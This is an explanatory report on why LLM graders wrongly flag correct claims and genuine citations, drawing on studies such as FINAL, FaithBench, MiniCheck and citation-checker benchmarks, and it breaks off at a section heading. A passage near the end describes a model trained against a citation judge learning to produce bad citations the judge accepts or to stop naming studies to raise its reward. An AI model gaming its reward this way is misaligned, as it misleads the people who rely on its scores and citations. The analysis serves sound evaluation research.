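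The measured error rate also depends on how the claims for review are chosen. In *Poli-Bias* (2026), a study of political bias, two people scored 50 pairs of answers without seeing the model judges' scores. Agreement between Claude and the people was 0.69 on the half that the researchers drew uniformly and 0.24 on the half that they chose for disagreement, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The two people also agreed less with each other on the second half (0.67 against 0.81), so those pairs were harder for people too. A team that reviews only disputed flags will therefore underestimate its grader's accuracy. To estimate the overall error rate, it needs to review a random sample or weight the results by how often each kind of case occurs.

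Someone should read the test items before calculating any results. *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora* (Ballı, 2026) describes a test in which a wrongly applied setting made one model judge appear 32 percentage points less accurate in Turkish than in English. The setting was meant for the judges' one-word verdicts, but it also cut off the false answers that another model was writing for the test, leaving fragments of a few words. None of the statistical checks exposed the fault. The gap persisted when the sample grew from 50 items to 500, and a controlled experiment seemed to confirm it. Ballı found the fault only by reading the answers, and the gap disappeared once he corrected the setting. He recommends first reading 15 to 20 generated items from each condition.

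## Which harmless features of an answer get flagged?

The most detailed breakdown of what triggers false positives comes from Peisakhovsky, Gekhman and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs*. They asked four language models to find errors in news summaries, then read 100 false positives from each model and sorted them into five kinds. Harmless rewording was one of the five, but two others were more common.

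### The FINAL benchmark

The FINAL (Factual Inconsistencies Localization) benchmark requires a grader to describe, in its own words, every error in a summary. Each description is a flag, and it counts as correct if it matches an error on a list that people wrote beforehand.

The summaries come from DeFacto, an older dataset in which annotators marked summaries as consistent or inconsistent with their source and explained the errors. Peisakhovsky and colleagues took 1,150 inconsistent summaries and 500 consistent ones. They rewrote the explanations so that each error had its own description, and discarded 64 summaries that were almost entirely made up. Then they asked GPT-4o to find as many more errors as it could and judged its suggestions themselves.

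This raised the number of known errors from 1,627 to 2,131. Of the 500 summaries DeFacto had marked consistent, 128 turned out to contain errors. Peisakhovsky and colleagues dropped 181 summaries they could not settle, which left 1,121 inconsistent and 284 consistent.

The new labels may favour GPT-4o, which was also one of the four models tested, because errors it tends to detect are more likely to be on the list. Two annotators independently judged its suggestions for a sample of 150 cases and agreed 88% of the time.

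The other three models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 405B, so all four date from 2024. When the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, between 59% and 68% of the errors they reported matched the human list. About four in five summaries contained an error, so precision would probably be lower on the output of a good model. Some unmatched reports were duplicates rather than false alarms in the usual sense, because a second report of the same error also counted against the grader.

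### Five kinds of false positive

The definitions below are from Peisakhovsky and colleagues, and the mistaken flags are invented ones on the ferry answer:

| Kind | Definition | Mistaken flag |
|---|---|---|
| Missed deduction | The grader does not recognise a fact that follows directly from the source | "The notice gives no figures for fare income." |
| Omission | The grader treats a detail missing from the answer as an error | "The answer leaves out the €5 fare." |
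| Overly literal | The grader treats a superficial change in wording as an error | "The operator replaced the engines. It did not swap them." |
| Overlooked information | The grader misses something that the source states outright | "The notice gives no date for the halt." |
| Invented | The supposed error concerns something that is in neither text | "The answer wrongly claims that the engines broke down." |

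Missed deduction and omission were the most common. A rubric that only tells the grader to accept rewording would not address either of them.

Deductions are hard to check because no single sentence in the source states them. To accept that fare income fell, the grader has to multiply the flat fare by the passenger numbers, which gives €2.06 million in 2023 and €1.86 million in 2024. An illustration from Peisakhovsky and colleagues involves a much smaller deduction. The source mentions "a Japanese spacecraft" and then "the Hayabusa2 probe", and the grader flags "Japan's Hayabusa2 spacecraft" because it fails to connect the two phrases. The instructions may contribute to such flags, since several of the FINAL prompts defined an inconsistency as information that "cannot be verified" by the text, without specifying how much reasoning counts as verification.

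Peisakhovsky and colleagues found the omission flags more surprising, since the prompts asked only about facts in the summary. The grader may be comparing the two texts and reporting any difference, whichever text contains the extra detail. Leaving out a key point can also be a real fault in a summary, though not one this grader was asked to find. Some of the omission flags may also come from the step-by-step prompts, which didn't mention omissions, whereas the prompts without step-by-step reasoning told the model to ignore them.

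An overly literal grader treats near-synonyms as different things. In the same illustration, the grader flags "spacecraft" in the summary because the source has "probe". That flag would be reasonable if the two words referred to different objects in the text, so the grader has to judge from context whether the change matters. Swapping "should" for "must" also changes only one word, but it can turn a recommendation into a requirement.

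A grader can overlook information because its search never found the passage, as with the missing flat fare in the first section. In FINAL, however, the model marked the relevant sentence as missing even though the prompt contained the whole text, so better retrieval could not have prevented these flags.

Graders may invent discrepancies partly because they are asked to list errors. Consistent with this, precision fell for three of the four models when the prompt said that errors were present. Invented discrepancies also overlap with excessive literalism. In an example from Peisakhovsky and colleagues, a grader reads "has returned" as a claim that the return was recent, then flags it because the source gives no date.

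### Paraphrases and trained classifiers

Rewording seems to cause more trouble for some small trained graders. In *Bias in the Tails*, Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) studied whether language models summarise a résumé differently when only the applicant's name changes. Each summary had three factual sentences, then one assessing the applicant's fit for a job. They checked the factual sentences with MiniCheck, which returns a probability that a document supports a given sentence. By default, a score below 0.5 means unsupported.

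Nghiem and colleagues then checked 50 third sentences that had scored below 0.6. They took one from each combination of four summarising models and eight groups of names, and drew 18 more at random. One of the authors labelled all 50, and GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 labelled them separately:

| Label | Human | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase of résumé content | 40 | 42 | 43 |
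| Mild deviation: evaluative wording, no invented facts | 7 | 4 | 6 |
| Hallucination | 3 | 4 | 1 |

Each model agreed with the human on 90% of the sentences, with a Cohen's kappa of about 0.62 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). By the human labels, 6% of the flags were correct if only hallucinations count, or 20% if mild deviations count as well. Nghiem and colleagues conclude that MiniCheck's flag counts are an upper limit on unsupported content. That holds only if MiniCheck misses few errors, and an audit of low-scoring sentences cannot measure how many it misses.

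The audit has other limits. The cutoff of 0.6 was deliberately set above the default, so some of the 50 sentences would have passed at the default setting. Third sentences also tended to score lower than first and second ones. With only 50 sentences, the share of paraphrases could plausibly be anywhere from about 67% to 89%, and the single human annotator may also have made mistakes. The great majority of sentences scored well, so the result does not mean that MiniCheck rejects most paraphrases. When real errors are rare, occasional failures on paraphrases can make up most of the flags.

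MiniCheck's scores can also vary widely between similar summaries. Nghiem and colleagues compared eight summaries of the same résumé, written by the same model for the same job, with only the name changed. For the third sentence of GPT-4o-mini's summaries, the highest and lowest scores differed by 0.30 on average. Some of that difference may come from which tasks the model mentioned, and some from how it phrased them. A grader with a fixed cutoff can therefore flag a sentence in one summary and pass its counterpart in another.

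A trained classifier like MiniCheck has no rubric, so its users can't instruct it to accept broad paraphrases or ignore a flattering adjective, and it gives no reason for a low score. The team using it can change the cutoff, retrain it, or send its flags to a second grader. Lowering the cutoff would reduce false positives but let more unsupported claims through, because the score does not distinguish an unusual paraphrase from a small invention. A prompted model can follow an instruction to distinguish them and can explain its verdict, though it may still fail to follow the instruction, as the omission flags in FINAL suggest.

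### True statements that the source does not contain

The diesel sentence in the ferry answer is harder to classify than a paraphrase, because whether it should be flagged depends on the rubric.

*FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduced the "benign" label for such statements. The label's full definition also covers statements that common sense or logical reasoning supports, as long as a reader finds them acceptable or welcome. An annotator could therefore call both the diesel sentence and the fare income sentence benign, although the second follows from the notice and counts as supported here.

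The label was also hard to apply. Bao and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 and 1 mean the same as for kappa. Alpha was 0.75 for summaries that were either clearly consistent or clearly unacceptable, 0.68 when benign cases were added to the consistent ones, and 0.58 when "questionable" was included as a separate class. Most of the 11 annotators were specialists in hallucination detection, and these figures reflect their labels after they had discussed their disagreements.

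Whether benign additions count can change which model looks best:

| Model | Summaries with unwanted content | Also counting questionable and benign content |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 39% | 66% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 44% | 62% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 49% | 84% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet was 5 percentage points behind GPT-3.5 Turbo on the narrow count and 21 points behind on the broad one. In 21% of Claude's summaries, the worst problem was a benign addition. GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo also swapped places at the top of the ranking between the two counts. These rates are high because Bao and colleagues selected summaries on which automatic graders disagreed, so the rates do not apply to ordinary summaries.

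When Bao and colleagues tested 12 graders on FaithBench, they counted benign cases as acceptable, which put graders that applied a source-only rule at a disadvantage. The graders' balanced accuracies (the average of sensitivity and specificity) ranged from 45% to 58%, where guessing gives 50%. The summaries were chosen to be difficult, which probably explains much of this, but the benign cases may also have contributed.

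In practice, graders often let true additions through. For each model, Peisakhovsky and colleagues read 150 errors it had missed in FINAL, and the most common kind was correct information that the source did not contain. For GPT-4o, this accounted for 102 of the 150. To test whether the model's own knowledge was responsible, they replaced the true details with false but similar ones, such as one British city for another. The grader then caught 88% of them. Chance may explain part of that increase, since they had selected statements the grader had already missed, but is unlikely to explain all of it.

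The grader therefore seems to mix the two standards from the first section. Its instructions are to check claims against the source, but it is less likely to flag a claim that it would rate as true without the source. Telling such a grader to allow common knowledge may remove fewer false positives than expected, because it already passes much of it.

The right rule depends on what the answer is for. The diesel sentence is useful background if a pupil asks why the change of engines matters, but in a summary of the ferry notice it misrepresents what the notice contains, even though it is true. A summary of a contract or a medical guideline calls for the strict rule, because readers will assume every statement comes from the document. A rubric should state which case applies, since the grader cannot reliably infer it from the source and the answer.

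### Recording the kind of support

A grader could also record how the source supports a claim and leave flagging to a separate rule. *From Binary Groundedness to Support Relations* (Sarkar, Poelitz and Kewenig, 2026) proposes labels such as direct quotation, paraphrase, deduction, induction, and support that depends on further assumptions. Their purpose is to help readers see which statements deserve scrutiny, but the labels could also help reduce false positives.

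The main example is an invented company report that gives total revenue as $847.2 million. Four commercial systems answered a question about the company's revenue. One gave the exact figure, another quoted it with part of its sentence, and a third rounded it to "over $847 million". The fourth wrote that "revenue" was $847.2 million. A yes-or-no grader could mark all four as supported, although the fourth assumes, perhaps wrongly, that the user meant total revenue.

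The table applies the idea to the ferry notice. The third and fourth claims are new, and the last row adds a category for claims with no support in the source:

| Claim | Kind of support | Source-only rule | Background knowledge allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ferry did not run for eleven weeks | Paraphrase | Accept | Accept |
| Fare income fell | Deduction | Accept | Accept |
| The ferry is quieter now | Depends on an assumption about electric motors | Flag | Accept |
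| The halt caused the fall in passengers | Induction: plausible but not certain | Flag | Flag if stated as fact |
| Diesel engines ignite fuel by compression | None: outside knowledge | Flag | Accept |

A team that changes its rule on background knowledge can apply the new rule to these labels instead of grading everything again. Disputes also become more specific, because two reviewers can agree that a claim is an induction and disagree only about whether to allow inductions.

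Sarkar and colleagues have not yet tested the labels. They plan to start with a long list drawn from linguistics and philosophy, and keep only the distinctions that annotators can apply reliably and readers find useful. They expect claims that depend on assumptions to be especially difficult, because almost any inference can be said to need an unstated premise. Even the deduction about fare income assumes that the operator refunded no tickets. FaithBench's agreement figures suggest that annotators disagree more when labels are finer, so the added flexibility may make a team's labeling less consistent.

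Another proposal, in *The Warrant Gap* (2026), uses the label "undercutter" for evidence that supports a claim locally but fails in context, such as when the claim leaves out a condition. For example, the annual passenger figure seems to support the statement that the ferry carried passengers throughout 2024, but the eleven-week halt contradicts it. To catch this, the grader has to read beyond the first supporting sentence, which should also help it avoid flags caused by overlooked information.

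### Errors from splitting

Many graders judge claims that a separate step has extracted from the answer. That step can itself cause false positives by removing context, changing the meaning, or turning something that was never a factual statement into a claim.

Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, give an example of lost context. A sentence reports that, on a podcast about electric vehicles, John Smith's support for government regulations clashed with the host's free-market views. A splitter reduces this to "John Smith supports government regulations". A grader that searches the web may find that he opposes healthcare regulation and flag the claim, even though this doesn't contradict the original sentence. The shortened claim looks complete, so the missing context may become apparent only after the search.

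They therefore tested whether missing context changed the verdict. They compared each claim with a version that included as much context as possible, searching separately for evidence on each version and recording whether it was supported. Across four splitters and two search set-ups, 4.4% to 5.9% of claims failed in their short form but passed in the fuller one, so lost context could cause a false positive in these cases. The reverse happened slightly more often, for 6.5% to 8.2% of claims. Some of these differences may have nothing to do with context, because two searches can return different evidence and the model that gives the verdicts can make mistakes. Even so, an extra false positive rate of a few per cent would be large for a grader that checks mostly correct text.

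A vague reference can also cause a false flag when the grader checks the claim only against a supplied document. *How Grounded is Wikipedia?* (2025) notes that claims split from a text may be impossible to interpret without it. The usual remedy is to rewrite each claim so that it makes sense alone, as with the fare claim in the first section. But the rewriting model can add a wrong detail, which a correct grader will then flag.

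Greetings, advice and opinions cause a different problem. Metropolitansky and Larson had three people label 6,490 sentences from Microsoft Copilot's answers, and in their final sample only 63% of sentences contained a factual claim. They then ran several splitters on the sentences, using GPT-4o for all of them:

| Splitter | Factual sentences skipped | Non-factual sentences that produced claims | Claims that did not follow from the answer |
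|---|---|---|---|
| DnD | 0.4% | 97.3% | 10.9% |
| SAFE | 0.5% | 93.5% | 3.4% |
| VeriScore | 32.2% | 2.1% | 0.8% |
| Claimify | 6.1% | 11.7% | 1.0% |

DnD and SAFE had no instructions for handling sentences without factual claims, and they extracted claims from nearly all of them. A closing line such as "I hope this helps you plan your trip" might become "The answer helps the user plan a trip", which no source can support. The table does not show how many of these claims a grader would flag. VeriScore avoided this problem but skipped about a third of the factual sentences, so a grader using it would leave those sentences unchecked. Claimify, which Metropolitansky and Larson designed themselves, first removes unverifiable content and sets aside sentences whose meaning it cannot determine.

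*DecMetrics* points out that treating everything as verifiable can penalise a model for writing hypotheticals. If the ferry answer included "Suppose the fare rose to €6", a splitter might produce "The fare rose to €6", and the grader would flag an increase that nobody had claimed. Removing the hedge "may" from "The new motors may have cut running costs" would likewise turn a cautious suggestion into an unsupported claim.

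The size of each claim affects the score even when the splitter makes no mistake. Suppose an answer states that the operator halted the service for twelve weeks in spring 2024 to replace the engines. The halt lasted eleven weeks, so the flag is correct, but a score that counts whole claims gives no credit for the correct season and reason. *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) separates a central statement from details such as time and place, and scores each part. The ferry claim would then have four parts (the halt, its length, its date and its purpose), and only the length would be wrong. On 157 biographies written by ChatGPT, TriQua's scores with its main model differed from human scores by 0.082 on average, compared with 0.090 for VeriScore. The improvement is small, but the grader also marks which detail is wrong, so a reviewer can settle the flag more quickly.

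Errors in splitting text into claims do not always affect the final score much. *VetScore* (2026), a study of veterinary question answering, describes a manual check of 120 text segments and the claims a model had split from them. Eleven segments had problems, including five slight changes of meaning and two unresolved references. Correcting the faulty splits by hand changed the scores of those segments by 0.07 on average, or 0.006 when averaged over all 120.

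The benefits of splitting are also uncertain. *MiniCheck* (2024), the paper that introduced the classifier, tested claims both whole and in pieces, rejecting a split claim if any piece failed. Splitting made almost no difference to GPT-4's accuracy and had mixed effects on trained classifiers. It also made checking two to four times as expensive. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) found that splitting helped when each piece was paired with its own evidence and the verdicts on the pieces were reliable. When the evidence was broader or the verdicts were noisier, splitting could make no difference or make results worse.

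In FINAL, splitting summaries into small facts caused more misses but no more false positives than step-by-step reasoning about the whole summary. Averaged over the four models, precision was 66% with splitting and 64% with step-by-step reasoning, while sensitivity was 48% and 57%. The splitting pipeline also merged repeated reports, because one error can appear in several small facts. For example, if an answer wrongly named the government as the body that introduced new measures, the error could appear in both "The government made a presentation" and "The government introduced new measures", and would be flagged twice without merging.

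## Why are genuine citations flagged?

The ferry answer gives "VF-AR24:12" as the source of its passenger figures. The citation is genuine, but a grader could call it hallucinated for several unrelated reasons. It might misread the abbreviation, fail to find the annual report, think the report concerns something else, or overlook the figures on page 12. A single verdict of "hallucinated citation" merges four questions, and each has its own false positives:

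| Question | How a genuine citation can fail | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Can the checker read the reference? | It has an unfamiliar format or identifier | The checker takes "VF-AR24" for a journal and "12" for a volume number |
| Does the work exist? | The database record is missing or incomplete, or the work is newer than the grader's training data | The annual report is on the operator's website but in no library database |
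| Is the work relevant? | The grader sees too little of it, or expects it to prove the claim | The search finds the report's title page, which does not mention passengers |
| Does the work support the claim? | The support is partial or spread over two sources | The report gives passenger numbers, and a separate price list gives the flat fare |

A citation can also pass some of these checks and fail another. *Position* (Taranukhin and Shwartz, 2026), a paper on legal answers, describes someone who lost a US federal case against the Department of Veterans Affairs and asks whether they have 30 days to appeal. The person is told yes, with a citation to a real rule on appeal deadlines that sets a 30-day limit. But a neighbouring rule allows 60 days when a federal agency is a party, so the citation does not support the advice. A grader should flag the citation as unsupported but not as fabricated.

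### Reading the reference

Before a checker can look up a reference, it has to identify the title, authors and other fields. Li, Lin and Ma (2026), in *Source or It Didn't Happen*, tested how much this step matters. They collected real bibliography entries, introduced errors into some, and gave the same references to several checkers both as BibTeX, a file format that labels every field, and as an ordinary PDF.

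| Checker | Genuine references flagged, BibTeX | Genuine references flagged, PDF |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucinator | 31 of 1,023 (3%) | 99 of 579 (17%) |
| CiteTracer | 34 of 1,023 (3%) | 69 of 1,015 (7%) |
| GPT-5.5 | 60 of 1,023 (6%) | 50 of 1,015 (5%) |

Li and colleagues' own checker, CiteTracer, and the open-source tool Hallucinator both flagged more genuine references in PDFs, probably because they extracted some fields wrongly. The comparison for Hallucinator is rough because its PDF results cover only 579 genuine references. GPT-5.5, used as a chatbot with an audit prompt, did no worse on PDFs.

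Extraction errors are partly avoidable. In a separate test, Li and colleagues found that a rule-based parser extracted authors correctly for 85.6% of references. When a language model reread the text, accuracy rose to 98.2%.

Of the same benchmark's genuine references, 338 were unchanged, 342 differed only in format (an abbreviated venue, initials for first names, or different capitals in the title), and 343 had a long author list shortened to "et al." The results combine the three groups, so they don't show whether format by itself causes flags. But Hallucinator had 31 false positives on BibTeX in total, so it flagged at most 9% of the format-only variants.

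These variations are common, and a grader may have much more trouble with an internal document number such as "VF-AR24:12". None of the studies discussed here isolates citation format as the cause of a flag, so the effect is plausible but unmeasured. Measuring it would require giving a grader the same claim and source several times, changing only the citation format.

### Finding the work

Reference checkers usually search bibliographic databases for a matching record. Badalova and Mayr (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, tested five such tools on 104 references from three documents. They had checked every reference by hand and found 71 genuine and 33 problematic. The problems included wrong titles, authors or DOIs (permanent identifiers for publications), and works they could not trace.

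| Tool | Genuine references flagged (of 71) | Problematic references caught (of 33) | Share of flags that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalluCiteChecker | 20 (28%) | 18 (55%) | 47% |
| Hallucinator | 28 (39%) | 29 (88%) | 51% |
| CheckIfExist | 34 (48%) | 31 (94%) | 48% |
| RefChecker | 36 (51%) | 32 (97%) | 47% |
| HalRef | 53 (75%) | 24 (73%) | 31% |

HalRef flagged genuine and problematic references about equally often, so its flags were almost useless for telling them apart. The other four tools did distinguish between the two groups, but about half of their flags were still wrong.

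Precision would be much lower on ordinary papers, where bad references are rarer. Badalova and Mayr cite an estimate that 0.39% of references in arXiv preprints from 2025 were hallucinated. At that rate, and with the error rates in the table, fewer than 1% of the flags from any of the five tools would be correct. This figure somewhat understates the tools' usefulness, because they also check for lesser faults such as a wrong DOI, which may be more common than invented works.

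Badalova and Mayr attribute the tools' failures to poor extraction from PDFs, sensitivity to BibTeX formatting, gaps in databases, limits on database queries and misconfigured extra components. They do not count the false positives from each cause. Database coverage alone cannot explain why some tools had more false positives than others, because HalluCiteChecker searches only three databases and had the fewest. The test was small, and one document supplied 26 of the 33 problematic references.

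A database record can also lack a detail that the citation includes, such as a page range. The detail is then unconfirmed, but not contradicted. Li and colleagues tested this with 180 references to real works, adding to each an invented volume, page range, publisher or location that no database recorded. The right label was "potential", meaning that a person should check. GPT-5.5 used that label for only 7 of the 180 in BibTeX form and called at least 154 hallucinated. The details were invented, but GPT-5.5 had no record that contradicted them, so it would probably treat a genuine page number the same way if the database omitted it.

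### Separating fabricated references from faulty ones

A reference with the wrong year needs correcting, but a reference to a work that doesn't exist may be a sign of misconduct or careless use of a language model. *How does GPTZero's Hallucination Check detector work*, by Shmatko and Esau, describes how a commercial checker from GPTZero, which sells software for detecting AI-written text, tries to tell the two apart.

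The checker looks for each reference in its own database, in outside databases and on the web. It then compares the closest matches with the reference on six points: title, authors, publisher or journal, date, web address and DOI. Title and authors carry the most weight. Fixed rules turn the comparison into one of five classes, somewhat simplified here:

| Class | Main condition |
|---|---|
| Exists | Title and authors match a real work |
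| Exists with minor issues | The work is real, but a detail such as the year is wrong |
| Fake | The title or the authors do not match |
| Unknown | The reference cannot be checked, such as a private letter |
| Unsure | None of the other classes fits |

A language model helps compare the fields, because similar differences in wording can matter a lot or not at all. Shmatko and Esau give the example of "Harry Potter and the Philosopher's Stone", which American readers know as "Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone". Those titles should match, but "The Girl with the Dragon Tattoo" and "The Girl with the Golden Tattoo" should not, even though they also differ by one word.

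The checker labelled only 2 of 419 references from published papers as fake, a false positive rate of 0.5%. It labelled another 26 as partial matches and 2 as unknown, so a team that flagged everything except full matches would have a false positive rate of 7.2%. The class for minor issues was less reliable. In a separate test on difficult references, the checker recognised only 5 of the 11 that belonged in that class.

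Li and colleagues got a very different result when GPTZero's checker flagged 372 of the 1,001 genuine references in their PDFs, or 37%. Part of the gap may come from scoring, since they reduced the checker's output to "real" or "hallucinated". Many of their references also had abbreviated names and shortened author lists, and the two tests may have used different versions of the software. Neither test is independent, because GPTZero sells the checker and Li and colleagues built a rival. A team considering this tool should test it on a sample of its own references.

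### Evidence newer than the grader

A grader without search can rely only on what it learned in training to judge whether a study exists. In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) found that this can make it flag nearly every real study it checks.

The Oxford team studied medical errors that graders miss. They had OpenAI's o3 model answer questions from HealthBench, a set of health questions with scoring criteria written by doctors. Another model then inserted a single error into each answer, such as a wrong dose or an invented study. Twelve clinicians reviewed 117 pairs of original and altered answers, with two clinicians per pair. In 80% of the reviews, they judged that the error could change the diagnosis or treatment.

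Even so, the original and the altered answer received the same score in 58% of HealthBench pairs, and in 77% and 89% of pairs on two other medical benchmarks. Invented evidence was among the hardest errors to detect. In HealthBench pairs where the altered answer contained invented evidence, the original scored higher in 19% and the altered answer in 16%, so the score barely distinguished between them. Doctors who write criteria in advance cannot know which study a model will invent, and in 95% of these cases no question-specific criterion covered the invented evidence.

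Farrow and colleagues wrote a criterion for each type of error. The criterion for fabricated evidence applied when an answer cited a fictional study, statistic or guideline. With this criterion, GPT-4.1 flagged 90.6% of the answers that contained fabricated evidence and only 1.1% of the matching original answers.

Those figures suggest an excellent grader, but its explanations suggested that it was judging from memory whether a study seemed likely to exist. To test this, the team replaced the invented studies in some answers with real ones that they had verified by hand:

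| Evidence in the answer | Flagged as fabricated |
|---|---|
| Original answer, nothing inserted | 1.1% of 436 |
| Invented evidence | 90.6% of 436 |
| Real study published after 2024 | 29 of 30 (97%) |
| Real study published before 2024 | 8 of 10 (80%) |

GPT-4.1 flagged real studies about as often as invented ones. It seems to have flagged answers for citing a specific study, whether or not the study was real. Probably few of the original answers cited one, which would explain why the grader flagged so few of them. A team that measured false positives only on the original answers would have found a rate of 1.1% and missed the problem. A test set for measuring false positives on citations needs to include answers with genuine citations.

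The age of a study explains some of these flags. GPT-4.1 dates from 2025, and it flagged one study as fictional with the explanation that 2026 "is in the future". Telling the grader today's date might prevent that mistake, but would not let it confirm that the study exists. Age cannot be the whole explanation, because GPT-4.1 also flagged 8 of the 10 older studies (80%). With so few cases, the difference between 97% and 80% could be due to chance.

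The team inserted the real studies into answers that had contained invented ones. Another limitation of the test is that they report checking that the studies were real, but not that each one fitted the sentence around it. A poor fit might have led the grader to flag a real study, though this would still be a mistake because the criterion covered only fictional evidence.

Access to search should help a grader check whether a cited source exists, and Farrow and colleagues also tried that. They built a simplified version of SAFE, the search-based checker described in the first section. GPT-4.1 split each answer into about 32 claims, searched Google for each one and decided whether the results supported it. They ran it on 380 pairs in which the original and the altered answer had received the same score under the HealthBench criteria.

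The splitter turned the inserted error into a checkable claim in 88.7% of pairs, and the grader flagged 87.5% of those claims. It caught all 35 cases of invented evidence. But it also flagged claims in 55.3% of the original answers.

It is unclear how high a false positive rate this implies. Farrow and colleagues caution that nobody had verified the original answers, so some of the flags may have marked real errors. They also describe the figure in two ways. In the main text, 55.3% is the share of original answers that contained flagged claims. With 32 claims per answer and independent errors, a flag rate of only 2.5% per claim would produce that figure. But according to a note to the results table, the grader checked only the original version of the claim that was later altered to introduce an error. In that case, the grader rejected more than half of the individual claims it checked. The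 experiment shows that search can find errors the scoring criteria missed, but not how many correct claims a search-based grader flags.

### Relevance and support

Once a grader has the cited page, it must still decide whether the page is relevant and whether it supports the claim. In *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?*, Leung, Lumer and colleagues (2026) tested eight language models on these two questions.

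The test material was a long generated report on 25 topics, from black holes to beekeeping, with links to web pages. Deliberate errors, such as a wrong date or a link to an unrelated page, were put into about 60% of the claims, and the rest were left unaltered. Each judge saw one claim and one cited page at a time. Each of the 624 pairs required a verdict on relevance and another on support, for a total of 1,248 decisions. Six language models proposed the reference labels, and a person reviewed them all and settled the 378 on which the models disagreed.

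By these labels, 79.3% of the cited pages were relevant but only 18.4% supported the claim. The error rates below are approximations calculated from the published accuracy scores and pass rates. For F1, accepting a citation is the positive outcome.

| Judge | F1, support | Supported claims rejected | Unsupported claims accepted | Relevant pages rejected | Irrelevant pages accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
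| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.671 | 18% | 14% | 15% | 23% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.724 | 19% | 10% | 29% | 8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.708 | 20% | 10% | 39% | 9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.750 | 32% | 3% | 22% | 6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.710 | 33% | 5% | 14% | 12% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.726 | 37% | 3% | 46% | 1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.670 | 45% | 2% | 30% | 5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.649 | 47% | 2% | 25% | 5% |

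GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.1 Pro have almost the same F1 on support, but Gemini wrongly rejected 45% of the supported claims, compared with 18% for GPT-5.4-mini. GPT-5.4-mini accepted seven times as many unsupported claims as Gemini. Someone who chose a judge by F1 would miss these differences. Only about 115 pairs were truly supported, so each rejection rate is uncertain by up to 9 percentage points either way, and smaller gaps may be due to chance.

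More expensive judges were not reliably better. The cost per decision varied 49-fold, and GPT-5-mini, one of the cheapest judges, had the highest F1 on relevance. That lead may be slightly inflated, because GPT-5-mini was one of the six models that proposed the labels. Claude Opus 4.6, which had the highest F1 on support, was another. All the results come from a single document full of deliberate errors, and ordinary citations may be easier to judge.

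All eight judges were too strict on relevance, and the wording of the prompt is a likely reason. The prompt included an instruction to consider whether the page provided "supporting information" for the claim. A judge could therefore see correctly that an on-topic page contradicted the claim, but wrongly mark the page as irrelevant. Leung and colleagues report that on-topic pages that contradicted the claim caused most of the disagreements about relevance among the six labelling models.

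A grader can also flag a genuine citation because it supports only part of a claim. The prompt required a score of zero when facts were contradicted, missing or unverifiable, and had no separate score for partial support. Suppose the ferry answer stated that passenger numbers fell because of the eleven-week halt, and cited the annual report. If the report gave the numbers but no reason for the fall, it would support half of the claim. A grader that can only accept or reject the whole claim has to either flag the supported half or pass the unsupported half.

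Taranukhin and Shwartz propose finer labels for legal citations, including direct, inferential and partial support. A source gives inferential support when the claim follows from it by a stated legal step, such as applying a definition. They warn that a strict reading will reject such support even when it is legitimate. They also expect mistakes when the grader's stored collection lacks a source that the answer validly relied on. They tried their labels on 42 pairs of claims and legal sources from answers they wrote themselves, so they have not yet measured how often either mistake occurs in practice.

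Support split between two sources is harder to detect, because a grader that reads one page at a time may reject both citations. If the annual report gave the passenger numbers and a price list gave the flat fare, the two together would show that fare income fell, but neither would alone. The benchmark of Leung and colleagues cannot measure this kind of false positive, because its reference labels also cover one page at a time. About 40% of the claims had no deliberate error, yet only 18.4% of the pairs passed on support, so many unaltered claims probably failed too. Split support may account for some of those failures, but the published results do not show how many.

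### When the judge supplies the reward

Developers also use citation judges to train models. In reinforcement learning, a model writes many answers, a judge scores them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The model therefore learns from the judge's mistakes as well as its correct verdicts.

Suppose a model is rewarded for the share of its citations that a judge accepts as supporting their claims. With GPT-5.4-mini as the judge, the model would earn credit for 82% of its good citations and 14% of its bad ones. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, it would earn credit for 55% of the good ones and 2% of the bad ones. Both judges favour good citations, but the model may learn to produce the kinds of bad citation that a lenient judge accepts. A strict judge rejects many good citations, and Leung and colleagues warn that the model may respond by hedging more or citing less, though they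 did not train a model to test this.

The harm also depends on which good citations the judge rejects. If the rejections are random, they make training noisier, but good citations still earn more reward on average. If the judge mainly rejects certain kinds of citation, the model can increase its reward by avoiding those kinds. A judge that behaved like GPT-4.1 in the fabricated-evidence test would penalise almost any named study, and a model could most easily avoid the penalty by no longer naming studies.

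False positives can also spread from one claim to the next. *Chaining the Evidence* (2026) describes a reward for models that answer questions by searching the web in several steps. A language model judges each factual statement. A statement earns credit only if the cited pages fully support it and other supported statements connect it to the final answer. If the judge wrongly rejects one statement, correct statements that connect to the answer through it can lose credit too. If errors are independent, a judge that wrongly rejects 18% of correct statements would accept every statement in a chain of four correct ones 45% of the time. At a rejection rate of 45%, it would accept all four 9% of the time.

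## Why do graders come to flag more as they are revised?

When a team finds an error its grader missed, it usually revises the grader to catch similar errors. The revised grader may also flag more correct claims, and over several rounds the extra false positives can outnumber the extra errors caught. None of the studies discussed here follows one grader through a series of revisions, so this drift is an inference from separate experiments that change the rules, the wording, the model or the people who set the standard. Some of these changes made graders more lenient.

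### Being stricter and being better

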